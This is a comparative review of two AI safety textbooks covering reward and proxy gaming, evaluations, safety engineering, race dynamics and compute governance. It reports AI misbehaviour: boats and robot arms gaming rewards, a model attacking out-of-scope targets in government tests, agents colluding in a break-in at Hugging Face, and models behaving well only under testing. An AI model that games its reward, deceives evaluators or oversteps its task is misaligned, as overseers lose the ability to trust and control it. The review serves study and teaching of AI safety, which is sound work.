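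Both books use the example of an AI system that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which boats score points by hitting targets. Its developers wanted it to win the race, but it learned to go round in circles, crashing and hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a boat hits 20 targets worth 10 points each on its way to the finish, and that three targets in one corner reappear every ten seconds. Finishing the race earns 200 points, while circling in that corner for five minutes earns 900. CeSIA's Atlas reprints Hendrycks's figure and caption, which adds "proxy gaming" to the terms students have to tell apart.

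CeSIA explains particularly well why sensible people would reward the wrong thing. A system that learns from rewards starts by acting at random, and it can only learn from a reward that it stumbles on. If reaching a goal takes 20 correct moves in a row, with four options each time, a random player succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. Developers therefore add small rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. According to CeSIA, the boat's developers did this by rewarding points, because they thought that winning was the best way to score them.

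CeSIA's more general explanation is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people or machines try hard to maximise it. CeSIA also says that most models are "goal optimizers", which is a little misleading. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, so a boat can learn to circle without having points as a goal in any interesting sense. The Atlas team discusses whether a trained system has goals of its own separately, in the chapter on generalization.

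CeSIA also imagines a cleaning robot that makes a mess so that it can earn more rewards by cleaning it up. Students are better off reading this example than listening to it, because the AI-generated audio version presents the robot as a real experiment. Grey and Segerie list errors in the audio on the chapter's opening page and warn of "a lot of AI slop at the end".

Hendrycks describes a real robot arm that was supposed to grasp a ball in front of a camera. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to have grasped it. Hendrycks uses this as an example of deception. It could also be called proxy gaming, because the arm was rewarded for looking successful, or reward tampering in CeSIA's sense, which includes interfering with the sensors. None of these labels is wrong, but "deception" suggests an intention to mislead, which the arm didn't need in order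 to repeat a movement that had earned a reward.

The books differ more in their remedies than in their definitions. Grey and Segerie concentrate on better ways to tell a system what people want. In behavioural cloning, the system copies what people do, while in inverse reinforcement learning it infers their goals from their behaviour. Learning from feedback helps when people can recognise good work but can't describe it. Their example is a simulated figure learning to do a backflip, where it is difficult to write a reward by hand. Instead, people pick the better of two short clips, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward. Companies train chatbots in a similar way, with people comparing answers instead of clips.

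But the second model is a proxy too, and the first may learn to exploit its mistakes. Hendrycks makes this easier to see by putting proxy gaming under robustness rather than alignment, in the same section as adversarial examples, and ending the section with systems that game an AI evaluator. On this view, developers have to describe the goal well and also make the measure hold up against a system that is, in effect, searching for its weak points.

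Developers need both approaches, for example when testing AI models. NIST, the American standards institute, says that an evaluation's tasks and scoring must measure what the evaluator intended and resist gaming by the model. The Atlas better prepares students for the first requirement, and Hendrycks's book for the second.

### Two statements about AI, checked against 2026

Grey and Segerie open the chapter on evaluations with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI published in late 2024. The best models could then solve less than 2 per cent of them. The mathematician Terence Tao predicted that the problems would "resist AIs for several years at least", though Grey and Segerie's introduction wrongly credits this prediction to the benchmark's creators. A few months later, OpenAI's o3 scored 25.2 per cent. Grey and Segerie conclude that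 tools for measuring AI become obsolete almost immediately.

That has held up well. In July 2025, Epoch launched Tier 4, a harder set of problems on which the best model scored about 5 per cent. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version, then solved the one problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Tier 4 lasted about 14 months, which is not quite "almost immediately" but very short for a test of research-level mathematics.

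Grey and Segerie's story leaves out errors in the tests themselves. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, so early scores were less exact than they looked. A student should therefore ask whether a test is sound, as well as whether it is still hard enough for current models. Astra's score was on the corrected set, so the errors do not account for the progress.

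Hendrycks's statement has aged worse. He distinguishes tasks that AI has reasonably solved, well enough to be useful despite some errors, from tasks it has reliably solved, well enough for uses where a mistake could be disastrous. He gives chatbots as an example of the first, calling their merely reasonable results "frustrating but essentially harmless". He contrasts them with self-driving cars, where the same error rate could kill people.

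In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra on simulated hacking tasks. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), the model, without being asked, attacked targets outside its task through software they relied on. It completed the attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

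OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off during the test, so these figures are not rates of harm in ordinary use. Hendrycks was writing about wrong answers, and a chatbot that only talks can do less damage than an agent that acts. But companies now use the same models for both, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July was real. His distinction between reasonable and reliable performance is still sound, and it matters more now that these models can act. His example needs replacing, though, because the models behind chatbots now need to be reliable, as the cars do. Thirteen pages earlier, Hendrycks had suggested that AI might learn to hack before it could reliably do all the housework.

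## Systemic risk: accidents, complex systems and competition

Hendrycks spends three chapters, totaling 187 pages, on dangers that a better model alone would not remove. A system that passes every test can still cause an accident because its operators are in a hurry, because it interacts badly with other systems, or because a competitor has pushed its developer into an early release. Hendrycks therefore stresses the safety of the "sociotechnical systems that AI is part of". In these systems, people and technology interact, as in a driver and a car or a whole transport network.

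He treats AI safety as a special case of safety engineering, but wants readers to apply the field's general principles rather than its rules for aircraft or reactors.

### The parts of a risk

The chapter on safety engineering starts by defining three terms. A failure mode is a specific way a system could fail, such as an AI system pursuing the wrong goal. A hazard is a source of potential harm. A threat is a hazard with malicious intent, such as someone who contaminates training data to plant hidden behaviour in a model. A hazard does not always pose a risk. For example, a shark poses no risk to people if nobody is in the water.

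Hendrycks calculates the risk from a hazard by multiplying the probability of an accident by its severity, then adds up the hazards to get the total:

risk = Σ *P*(hazard) × severity(hazard)

A volcano that is likely to erupt in an uninhabited area poses little risk, and so does a dormant one beside a city. Similarly, a risk assessment of an AI system needs to cover both whether the system could seize control of a power grid and how likely it is to try.

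A longer version separates the hazard from the people it might hurt:

risk = Σ *P*(*h*) × severity(*h*) × exposure(*h*) × vulnerability(*h*)

The risk from a wet floor is the product of four terms. Exposure depends on how many people walk across the floor and how long it stays wet. Probability is how likely each person is to slip, severity is how hard the floor is, and vulnerability is how easily their bones break. Because the terms multiply, several modest measures can reduce the risk more than one drastic measure. Halving all four terms cuts the risk to a sixteenth, while cutting one by 90 per cent cuts it only to a tenth.

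Hendrycks links the equation's terms to three areas of research. Robustness reduces vulnerability, monitoring reduces exposure, and control reduces probability and severity. The terms and research areas match only loosely. For example, he says more accurate proxies would reduce our vulnerability to proxy gaming, but he defines vulnerability as how much an accident hurts us, and a better proxy mainly makes the accident less likely. This matters little because he offers the equation as a way to find remedies, not as rigorous mathematics.

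The equation works worst for existential risks, the ones he cares about most. He suggests dividing by the ability to cope, or capacity to recover. An existential catastrophe allows no recovery, so its risk comes out as astronomically large or infinite. If it is infinite, reducing the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 1 per cent leaves it infinite, and the equation does not reflect the improvement. Elsewhere in the chapter he mentions a more useful target, which is to keep the chance of existential catastrophe below 0.01 per cent per century. He prefers this kind of target to talk of "solving the alignment problem", which suggests that the risk could be brought to zero and may distract people from measures that would greatly reduce it.

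### Nines of reliability

Reliability is the probability that a system does not fail. Hendrycks measures it in nines: a system that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine, 99 per cent is two nines, and 99.9 per cent is three. If *p* is the reliability as a decimal, the number of nines is

*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*)

Each additional nine makes failures ten times rarer. The last column of this table, an addition to his figures, gives the chance that 1,000 tasks all succeed if their results are independent.

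| Reliability | Nines | Average number of tasks up to the first failure | Chance that 1,000 tasks all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 10 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 2 | 100 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 4 | 10,000 | 90% |

A system that completes each task correctly 99.9 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a mistake (0.999 to the power of 1,000). Counting the nines in a reliability figure makes differences in reliability easier to see than comparing percentages does. Improving from 99 to 99.99 per cent makes failures a hundred times rarer, while improving from 40 to 80 per cent makes them only three times rarer.

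The number of nines does not measure how bad a failure would be. A game-playing program and a self-driving car can both have three nines, though the car's mistakes are far more dangerous. If a single failure would destroy civilisation, the average time to the first failure is civilisation's expected lifespan, and adding one more nine makes it ten times longer.

Independence is a strong assumption for AI, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies that all work on 999 days out of 1,000 and all fail on the remaining day. Each copy has three nines of reliability, like the system in the table, but the failures are harder to deal with because they happen together. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and those were not independent failures.

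### Layers with the same hole

No safeguard is perfect, so Hendrycks recommends using several at once, which engineers call defence in depth. In the Swiss cheese model, each safeguard is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident can happen where the holes line up. He gives three examples of safeguards for an AI system: training it to reject harmful requests, giving it an "artificial conscience" that makes it less likely to sacrifice human wellbeing to its objective, and using other AI systems as watchdogs. He assumes that each safeguard stops 90 per cent of the dangerous cases that reach it. Out of 1,000 cases, 100 get past the first safeguard, ten past the second and one past the third, so together they stop 99.9 per cent, adding three nines of reliability.

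This calculation works only if the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 cases use a trick that fools all three layers, perhaps because the developers trained all three on similar data. Each layer can still stop 900 of the 1,000 cases on its own, but at least 20 cases now get through all three layers, rather than one case. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem, so the developers would have to test the layers together, against someone looking for a trick that beats them all.

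Hendrycks warns that layers of defense can interact in harmful ways. Someone who avoids other people to escape a virus may end up with a weaker immune system, and several monitoring systems may give operators contradictory instructions. His layers against unexpected abilities in new models should share fewer causes of failure because they work at different stages. A developer can scale up gradually, using three times the computing power of the previous training run rather than ten times, then test for dangerous abilities, release the model to a few users first, and watch for anomalies afterwards.

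Defence in depth is one of eight design principles in the chapter, and most of the others apply easily to AI. Under the principle of least privilege, an AI agent gets only the access it needs for its task. Separation of duties divides a process among several specialised systems so that none can misuse the whole. A fail-safe limits the harm when something goes wrong, as a lift's brakes do by clamping shut if the cable snaps.

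Antifragility, or growing stronger through adversity, is riskier. Microsoft designed its chatbot Tay to keep learning from Twitter users after its release in 2016. Tay soon posted racist and sexist remarks, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours.

The chapter also distinguishes preventing an accident from limiting its damage. The Titanic's builders did well at prevention by dividing the hull into watertight compartments, but people trusted these so much that the ship sailed with too few lifeboats. An AI developer that relies entirely on testing before release could make the same mistake.

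### Accidents without a broken part

Hendrycks considers the Swiss cheese model useful but too simple, because it encourages people to look for a chain of failures, which some accidents don't have. NASA's Mars Polar Lander had thrusters to slow its descent and leg sensors to detect the landing, so that the software could then switch the thrusters off. When the legs unfolded above the surface, the sensors registered a landing, the software stopped the thrusters, and the spacecraft crashed, even though every part had done what its designers intended. Hendrycks presents this as the established cause, but NASA's investigators, who had no data from the final descent, called it only the most probable one.

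The conditions behind an accident may matter more than the event that triggered it. Hendrycks imagines an event planner whose guests keep spilling their drinks. The planner could ask the people who spilled them to be more careful, but a bigger venue would probably work better, because crowding makes it likely that somebody will spill. Engineers call the individual spill the "sharp end" and the crowding the "blunt end". For an AI company, the blunt end includes regulation, public pressure, competition, the cost of safety work, and safety culture, which is how seriously people in the organisation take safety and whether they act accordingly.

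Researchers disagree about how far good management can prevent accidents. According to normal accident theory, accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts interact in so many ways that nobody can foresee every failure. In a tightly coupled one, trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. More optimistic researchers point to "high reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which use hazardous technology with few accidents. Their staff report near misses, distrust simple explanations, monitor operations closely, practise dealing with surprises, and can raise an alarm whatever their rank.

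Hendrycks calls this debate unsettled, partly because both sides can claim the near misses as evidence. An aircraft carrier that narrowly avoids a disaster may have been lucky, or its crew may have been well prepared. He still suggests that AI developers could achieve high reliability by following the same principles, which seems too hopeful given the criticisms he then lists. Nuclear plant operators understand their technical processes almost completely, and those processes have barely changed for decades. An airline with a poor safety record soon loses its customers. AI developers understand much less about their models, replace them often, and can make money while neglecting safety. They should probably follow these principles anyway, but not expect the same accident rates.

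Other accident models start from the whole system. Jens Rasmussen's framework divides responsibility among six levels: government, regulators, the company, its management, frontline workers and the work itself. It helps readers see failures beyond the terrorists' actions in Hendrycks's story about the chief risk officer who resigned before terrorists used the company's model. The managers overruled the officer, the company had created the post only to comply with regulation, the regulators apparently accepted that, and the law allowed the company to stop the officer from speaking out.

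In STAMP, another of these models, each level maintains safety by placing constraints on the level below. A system can therefore be reliable but unsafe, if it reliably does something the constraints should have prevented. Sidney Dekker's "drift into failure" describes how such constraints weaken. People skip a check, nothing bad happens, and they conclude that the check was unnecessary. Many small decisions like this eventually put the organisation in danger, though nobody intended it.

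### Rare events that dominate the total

Tail events, such as the financial crisis of 2007–2008, are rare but have a considerable impact. They are difficult to handle with the risk equation because they change the average so much. In one of Hendrycks's charts, ordinary events have a median impact of about 3 and a mean of about 4. Adding one event with an impact of 10,000 leaves the median at about 3 but raises the mean to about 14.

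Whether to expect extreme events depends on the distribution. Human height is thin-tailed. Nobody is 100 metres tall, so adding one person to a large group hardly changes the average. Musicians' income is long-tailed, with the most successful 1 per cent of artists earning about 77 per cent of the revenue. The average of a long-tailed quantity can look stable for years until a single case changes it completely.

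Hendrycks uses a lottery to show what this does to cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a player has a 99.9 per cent chance of winning $15 and a 0.1 per cent chance of losing $10,000. The expected result is a gain:

0.999 × $15 − 0.001 × $10,000 = $4.985

If the chance of losing is 0.3 per cent instead, the expected result is a loss of about $15. The player would not quickly learn from experience which lottery they were playing, because even at 0.3 per cent there is a 22 per cent chance of playing 500 times without a loss.

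Hendrycks defines a black swan as "a tail event that was largely unpredictable to most people before it happened". His example is a turkey whose keepers feed and shelter it until the day they take it to the slaughterhouse. He also counts COVID-19 as a black swan, although epidemiologists had warned governments for years. *Safety Engineering* (Hendrycks, 2024), the chapter's summary on the book's website, recommends Nassim Taleb's *The Black Swan*, but Taleb has denied that the pandemic was one, on the grounds that it was predictable. The disagreement matters in practice because the remedy for a danger that experts saw coming is to listen to them, while the best anyone can do about one that nobody foresaw is to be cautious in general and prepare to improvise.

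Hendrycks concludes that we should demand evidence that AI is safe rather than wait for evidence that it is dangerous. He calls waiting for more information the "delay fallacy", because most new observations come from ordinary days and teach us little about catastrophes. People who prepare may never get credit, since a disaster they prevented looks like one that was never going to happen.

This is a good answer to anyone who takes an uneventful record as proof of safety, but it is less helpful for deciding how much caution is enough. Hendrycks admits that evidence of safety may be impossible to find, and a rule that required it would forbid almost any new technology. He gives some signs that a system is prone to tail events or black swans: one failure can rapidly affect many other parts, the system is complex, and it is new. He thinks all three apply to AI, but they also applied to the early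 internet, so they justify closer scrutiny but don't measure the danger.

### Ants, feedback and regulation

Hendrycks defines a complex system as one with many interconnected components that together show emergent features, which nobody could in practice work out by studying the components in isolation. A bicycle is not complex in this sense, because you can trace how the pedals turn the chain and the chain turns the wheel. A gas in a box is not complex either, because although it has too many particles to trace, averages are enough to predict its pressure.

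An ant colony is a complex system with emergent abilities, which the colony has but no individual ant does. A hundred army ants placed on the ground walk in circles until they die, but tens of thousands behave like a single intelligent animal, and ants can even form bridges out of their own bodies. A colony can also find its way back to food sources after months or years, although each ant remembers things for a few days at most.

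Feedback occurs when parts of a system affect each other in a loop. Positive feedback amplifies a change, while negative feedback dampens it. Hendrycks illustrates the consequences with an equation for an animal population:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *r* *x*ₙ (1 − *x*ₙ)

Here *x*ₙ is the population in generation *n*, as a fraction of the maximum the environment can support, and *r* is the growth rate. A small population has plenty of food and grows, while a large one runs short and shrinks. If two populations start at 20 and 20.1 per cent of the maximum and *r* is 3.2, both settle into the same pattern, alternating between about 51 and 80 per cent. If *r* is 3.8, one is at about 80 per cent after 13 generations and the other at about 55. Nobody can count wild animals precisely enough to forecast the second case, even though the equation is simple and has no randomness.

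Hendrycks thinks that automation could lead to more automation. AI systems make decisions too quickly for people to keep up, so people need more AI systems to handle related decisions and fix problems. Each step is reasonable, but the process could become very hard to reverse.

He also argues that neural networks are complex systems, and that researchers have had few successes in explaining them part by part. Grey and colleagues are more hopeful about that approach, and give most of the Atlas's last chapter to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks from their components. Hendrycks does not dismiss it, and he concedes that complexity depends partly on what we understand. Superconductivity seemed complex until physicists realised that they should look at pairs of electrons instead of single ones. The same could happen with neural networks, so calling them complex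 does not prove that interpretability will fail.

The main lesson for regulators is not to expect to get a rule right the first time. Tests of a small system may not be a good guide to a larger one, because complex systems often do not scale in proportion. In cities, for example, crime grows with population to the power of 1.15, so a city with twice as many people has about 2.2 times as much crime. Regulators could require new tests as systems grow, and a gradual release that gives them time to react.

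Rules also change the behaviour of the people they apply to. If a rule covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, developers have a reason to stay just below the limit. Hendrycks recommends looking for "leverage points", places where a small change to a system can make a large difference. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows listed twelve of them, with taxes and other adjustable numbers near the weak end and information flows, rules and the system's goals nearer the strong end. By that ranking, making companies publish their accidents should do more good than slightly raising a fine.

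The ranking is only a rule of thumb, since a large enough fine can change a company's goals too. Hendrycks prefers broad interventions to narrow ones, but he also warns about side effects, and a broad intervention may do more harm if it goes wrong because it reaches more of the system. This is a reason to begin with measures that are easy to undo.

### The race as a game

Competition is one of the conditions at the blunt end, and it is central to the book's longest chapter, which covers collective action problems. In these problems, each party acts in its own interest and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Hendrycks begins with the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known example in game theory. Two AI developers could face the same dilemma if each has to choose between doing thorough safety work and cutting it to release a model sooner. The numbers in the table are invented, higher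 is better, and developer A's result comes first.

| | B does the safety work | B cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| **A does the safety work** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cuts it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B does the safety work, A gets 3 by doing it too and 5 by cutting it. If B cuts it, A gets 0 by doing it and 1 by cutting it. A is better off cutting safety work either way, and so is B, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. Neither has to be reckless or malicious for this to happen. The table also leaves out everyone else, who may suffer most if a model is unsafe.

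Repeating the game can change the result. Suppose there is always an 80 per cent chance of another round, which makes five rounds on average. Both developers start out careful, but if one cuts safety work, the other cuts it in every later round. A developer that stays careful can expect 3 points in each of five rounds, or 15 in total. One that cuts safety work immediately can expect 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of four later rounds, or 9 in total. If the chance of another round is only 20 per cent, staying careful earns an average of 3.75 points and cutting earns 5.25. With these numbers, the developers can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 50 per cent.

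AI developers may not meet that condition. If they believe that the first company to build a very powerful system will win permanently, they will treat the current round as the last. Each must also be able to tell whether the other has cut its safety work, which is difficult to see from outside a company.

Enforcement works even if there is no next round. In the table, cutting safety work gains a developer 2 points if its rival is careful and 1 point if not, so an expected penalty of more than 2 points makes safety work the better choice in both cases. The fine has to exceed 4 points if a regulator catches half of all offenders, and 20 points if it catches a tenth. A regulator that catches more offenders can therefore set much smaller fines.

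In their primer on AI and collective action, summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum consider private markets and self-organisation by communities as possible solutions alongside government action. They also note that a race could bring beneficial AI sooner, an advantage missing from the table.

The developers may not be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because cutting safety work could also ruin the company that does it. Suppose this risk lowers the payoff for being the only one to cut safety work from 5 points to 2. Each developer then prefers to be careful as long as the other is, and cuts safety work only out of fear that the other will. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Credible inspections could solve it without fines, because the developers only need reassurance that the others are being careful. In a Prisoner's Dilemma,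 inspections without penalties wouldn't be enough, because a developer that knew the other was being careful could still gain by cutting safety work. The right remedy for a race between AI companies therefore depends on which game they are playing.

The rest of the chapter covers how cooperation can arise and why bargaining sometimes breaks down into conflict. The book's website also has appendices on evolutionary game theory and further ways to cooperate.

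### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks thinks that competition will shape AI systems as well as the companies that build them. He argues that natural selection can happen without genes, as long as individuals vary, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems seem to meet these conditions, since companies build different models, base new ones on old ones, and abandon those that do badly. Under strong competition, he expects selection to favour selfish traits, meaning those that help a system spread at people's expense. A system that deceives its users or makes itself hard to replace might do well even if nobody wanted it to behave that way.

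The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2024) object to this in *The selfish machine?*. They accept that AI development may meet a minimal definition of natural selection but deny that it must produce selfishness. Wild animals evolved without anyone directing the process, whereas people choose which AI systems to keep and copy. They compare this to domestication, in which breeders favour docile animals over aggressive ones. They think developers could select for obedience in the same way, even in a ruthless market.

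Hendrycks partly answers this in his first chapter, arguing that people have little real control over the selection because companies under competitive pressure do not choose the safest path. He cites OpenAI, which began as a non-profit and adopted a profit-making structure when it needed capital to keep up with richer rivals.

OpenAI's history is evidence that competition changes companies, but not that it produces selfish models. Customers mostly want AI systems that do as they are told, so developers will lose business if their systems openly disobey. Domestication fails when the breeder cannot see the unwanted trait. A breeder will notice a dog that bites, but a developer may not notice a model that has only learned to behave well under testing. The argument from evolution is therefore most convincing for hidden traits and for systems that copy themselves without supervision. Boudry and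 Friederich agree about self-copying systems and warn that AI systems that "go feral" could be a grave danger.

### Systemic risk in the Atlas

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie describe several systemic risks: power becomes concentrated, people lose political and economic influence, they depend on AI so much that their own abilities weaken, or society permanently locks in its current values. These are mostly outcomes, whereas Hendrycks's three chapters mostly explain mechanisms. For example, the Atlas identifies dependence on AI as a risk, and Hendrycks describes an automation loop that could produce it without anyone intending it.

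Grey and colleagues recommend some of the same remedies in the Atlas, including a better safety culture and several layers of safeguards. In the governance chapter, they argue that companies, states and international bodies all have to act because one layer alone may not be enough. But none of the book's nine chapters is mainly about accidents, complex systems or game theory.

The team knows about this difference. Its 2025 Manifund application praised the CAIS textbook's "systems-oriented foundation" and described chapters on systems theory and multi-agent alignment as "potential future planned chapters". Multi-agent alignment concerns interacting AI systems, such as the agents in the Hugging Face attack. The team also offered to write a chapter on cooperative AI if donors gave €94,000 for a year's work. The cheapest option, €47,000 for six months, covered updates to four existing chapters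 and at least one video. In September 2025 the Atlas still had the same nine chapters and none of these additions.

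## Governance: companies, states and treaties

Fines and inspections could slow a race between AI developers, and each book has a chapter on who might impose them. Hendrycks starts with how fast AI could make the economy grow, who would benefit, and who should be able to use it. He then moves from companies to states to international agreements, and ends with control of computing power. The Atlas starts with why AI is hard to regulate, then identifies something to control, and then discusses who should control it.

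In the Atlas's first version, *Chapter 04* (Martinet, 2024) covers only frontier AI, meaning highly capable general models that could seriously endanger the public, and leaves out military uses. The revised draft, *Chapter 4* (Martinet, Grey and Cizem, 2025), keeps both limits. Hendrycks, however, includes agreements on military AI.

### Growth and who gains from it

Hendrycks devotes about five pages to whether AI could cause explosive economic growth, and leaves the question open. According to one economic theory, for most of history more people produced more inventions, which increased the food supply and allowed the population to grow further. This feedback loop weakened in the 20th century as birth rates fell. AI could restart it, because companies can copy software as fast as they can build hardware to run it, and the copies could help design better AI. Some researchers think the world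 economy could then grow at more than ten times its present rate. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing at 30 per cent doubles in less than three.

Most of the objections concern bottlenecks. Suppose a tenth of all working time goes to tasks that AI cannot speed up, such as moving goods or looking after patients who want a human nurse. Even if everything else took no time, output could rise only tenfold, and growth would then stall until somebody automated the remaining tasks. New technology also spreads slowly. The first electric dynamo suitable for industry dates from the 1870s, but electricity did little for the American economy until the early 20th century.

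If AI could do every job at least as cheaply as a person, retraining workers would be pointless and most of the gains would go to the owners of the systems. Hendrycks suggests special taxes on AI or public ownership of some systems. He notes that American tax law already favours replacing people, because employers pay payroll tax on workers but not on software. Martinet and colleagues also worry about concentrated wealth, but they mostly raise the question of how governments should redistribute it, while Hendrycks compares ways to do so.

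### Wide or narrow access

Hendrycks leaves readers with a hard choice about how many people should have access to powerful AI. A small group with sole access could use it for surveillance, censorship and permanent control, which he calls top-down misuse. If everyone has access, anyone who wants to build a weapon could use it to do so, which is bottom-up misuse. Developers cannot undo a wide release, because people keep their copies.

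Numbers make bottom-up misuse look alarming. If each of *N* users independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is one in ten million, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.01 per cent with 1,000 users and 63 per cent with ten million. But *p* would change with the number of users, because someone who controls one of the world's few powerful systems, with nobody able to resist, can do far more harm than one user among millions. The formula is therefore a fair argument against giving everyone a dangerous ability, but it is little help in judging how safe a small group would be.

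Hendrycks describes a middle option called structured access. The developer keeps the model on its own computers, checks who its customers are and limits what they can do. This mainly reduces *p*, so *N* can stay fairly large. His example is OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020. A more recent example is GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reserved its full hacking abilities for a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026).

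Structured access still lets the developer decide who gets what access, so it does not remove the danger of top-down misuse. It also depends on security, since anyone who steals the model can use it without those controls. Hendrycks advises weighing the number and severity of likely misuses against the benefits. He thinks narrow restrictions on particular uses cause less unintended harm than broad restrictions on a model's abilities, but that broad restrictions may be necessary if the danger is severe or the narrow ones fail.

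He also asks whether the world would be safer with one dominant AI system or many of similar strength. A single system would have no rivals to race against, but one fault in it could be disastrous. Several systems could keep each other in check, unless they colluded. He thinks systems are more likely to collude if they are few, similar and free to communicate. But hundreds of supposedly isolated agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face, so large numbers alone are evidently not much protection.

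### Why AI is hard to regulate

Regulators usually know what a product is for, so they can test, for example, whether a medicine treats the illness it is meant to treat. Martinet and colleagues give three reasons why this is harder with AI.

The first is unexpected capabilities, meaning that developers do not know in advance everything a model will be able to do. GPT-3, for example, could do basic arithmetic, although nobody had specifically trained it to. A law that lists dangerous abilities could therefore miss ones that appear later.

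Other problems appear only after release. Users find prompts, known as jailbreaks, that bypass a model's safeguards, and developers build agents that combine a model with tools its makers never tested it with.

The third reason is proliferation. A model is a file of numbers that anyone who has it can copy, and nobody can recall every copy. Within weeks of Meta's release of Llama 2, there were thousands of modified versions, including some without the safety features. Martinet and colleagues call controlling the spread "a losing battle", which is a little too gloomy given that they recommend six ways to slow it, including staged releases and better security. Slowing the spread is worthwhile if defenders use the extra time to prepare.

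They also warn that companies use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, often with less scrutiny than a public launch would get. This warning has since proved justified. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and a regulator that looked only at products on sale could not have prevented it.

Because of these problems, Martinet and colleagues want governments to intervene early, at a point that officials can measure, that they can control, and that substantially affects what developers can build. Data meets only the last condition well. It shapes what a model learns, but it is easy to copy, and an inspector cannot tell from outside a building which data a developer is using. Computing power meets all three conditions. The revised draft moves data to an appendix.

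### Computing power as the common example

Both books cite *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in which Girish Sastry and colleagues argue that controlling computing power, or "compute", could help governments see who is building powerful AI, influence who can build it, and enforce rules. Hendrycks explains that compute is indispensable for AI and that it is physical, excludable and quantifiable. Unlike an algorithm that has leaked onto the internet, chips are in a particular place, their owner can stop other people using them, and an inspector can count them.

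Martinet and colleagues add that a few companies dominate the AI chip supply chain. NVIDIA designs most of the chips, TSMC manufactures the most advanced ones, and only ASML makes the machines TSMC needs for this. Governments with influence over these companies can restrict the supply to almost everyone else.

Compute is also easy to estimate. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, that makes

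6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

A single chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take nearly 3,000 years to do this. A developer could do it in about 104 days with 10,000 of these chips, but would have to buy or rent them from a supplier.

A rule based on compute places requirements on developers who cross a set threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, developers who use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model have to assess its risks, test it, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Governments could also require cloud companies to verify the identity of customers who rent large numbers of chips, as banks do for new account holders. Chips could one day keep tamper-resistant logs, confirm their location or stop an unauthorised training run, though Martinet and colleagues say such controls are still a long way off.

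They also suggest monitoring electricity, since the largest training runs can use hundreds of megawatts. Monitoring is much less useful near the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the 10,000 chips use 14 megawatts. A run exactly at the threshold over the same period would need fewer than 3,000 chips and about 4 megawatts, which would not look unusual for a data centre.

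Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. Martinet and colleagues point out that Llama-3 8B outperforms the larger Falcon 180B. The models' developers reported training them on about 15 trillion and 3.5 trillion tokens respectively, so by the rule of thumb the better model took only a fifth of the compute. A fixed threshold therefore misses a growing number of capable models as methods improve. It also doesn't account for improvements after training, such as giving a model longer to work on each answer. A small model specialised in biology might be dangerous without coming near the threshold, and a developer might eventually be able to spread training across many small sites.

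Strict controls on compute could also do harm. Companies already own more than 80 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and academics struggle to get enough to study the systems that companies build. If a licence to use large amounts of compute were expensive, even fewer people could check the companies' work.

Martinet and colleagues sensibly conclude that compute should determine which models are examined more closely, and that the results should determine what happens next. Developers of harmless large models would then have to do some extra testing, but this approach would still miss dangerous small models. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the European Commission designate models below the threshold, for example because they have a large number of users.

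### What companies promise

Hendrycks treats corporate governance largely as a question of who can overrule whom. Directors can replace a chief executive, and an internal audit team that reports directly to them can tell them what managers would rather keep quiet. Such a team would have helped the chief risk officer in his opening chapter. A company's legal form also matters, because a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic has more freedom than an ordinary American corporation to put a public purpose ahead of some profit.

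The Atlas concentrates on frontier safety frameworks, in which companies set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. A framework might, for example, require a company to have certain safeguards in place before releasing a model that can help someone make a biological weapon. The Atlas uses Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as its example. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write a framework. By March 2025, twelve companies, not all of them from that group, had published one.

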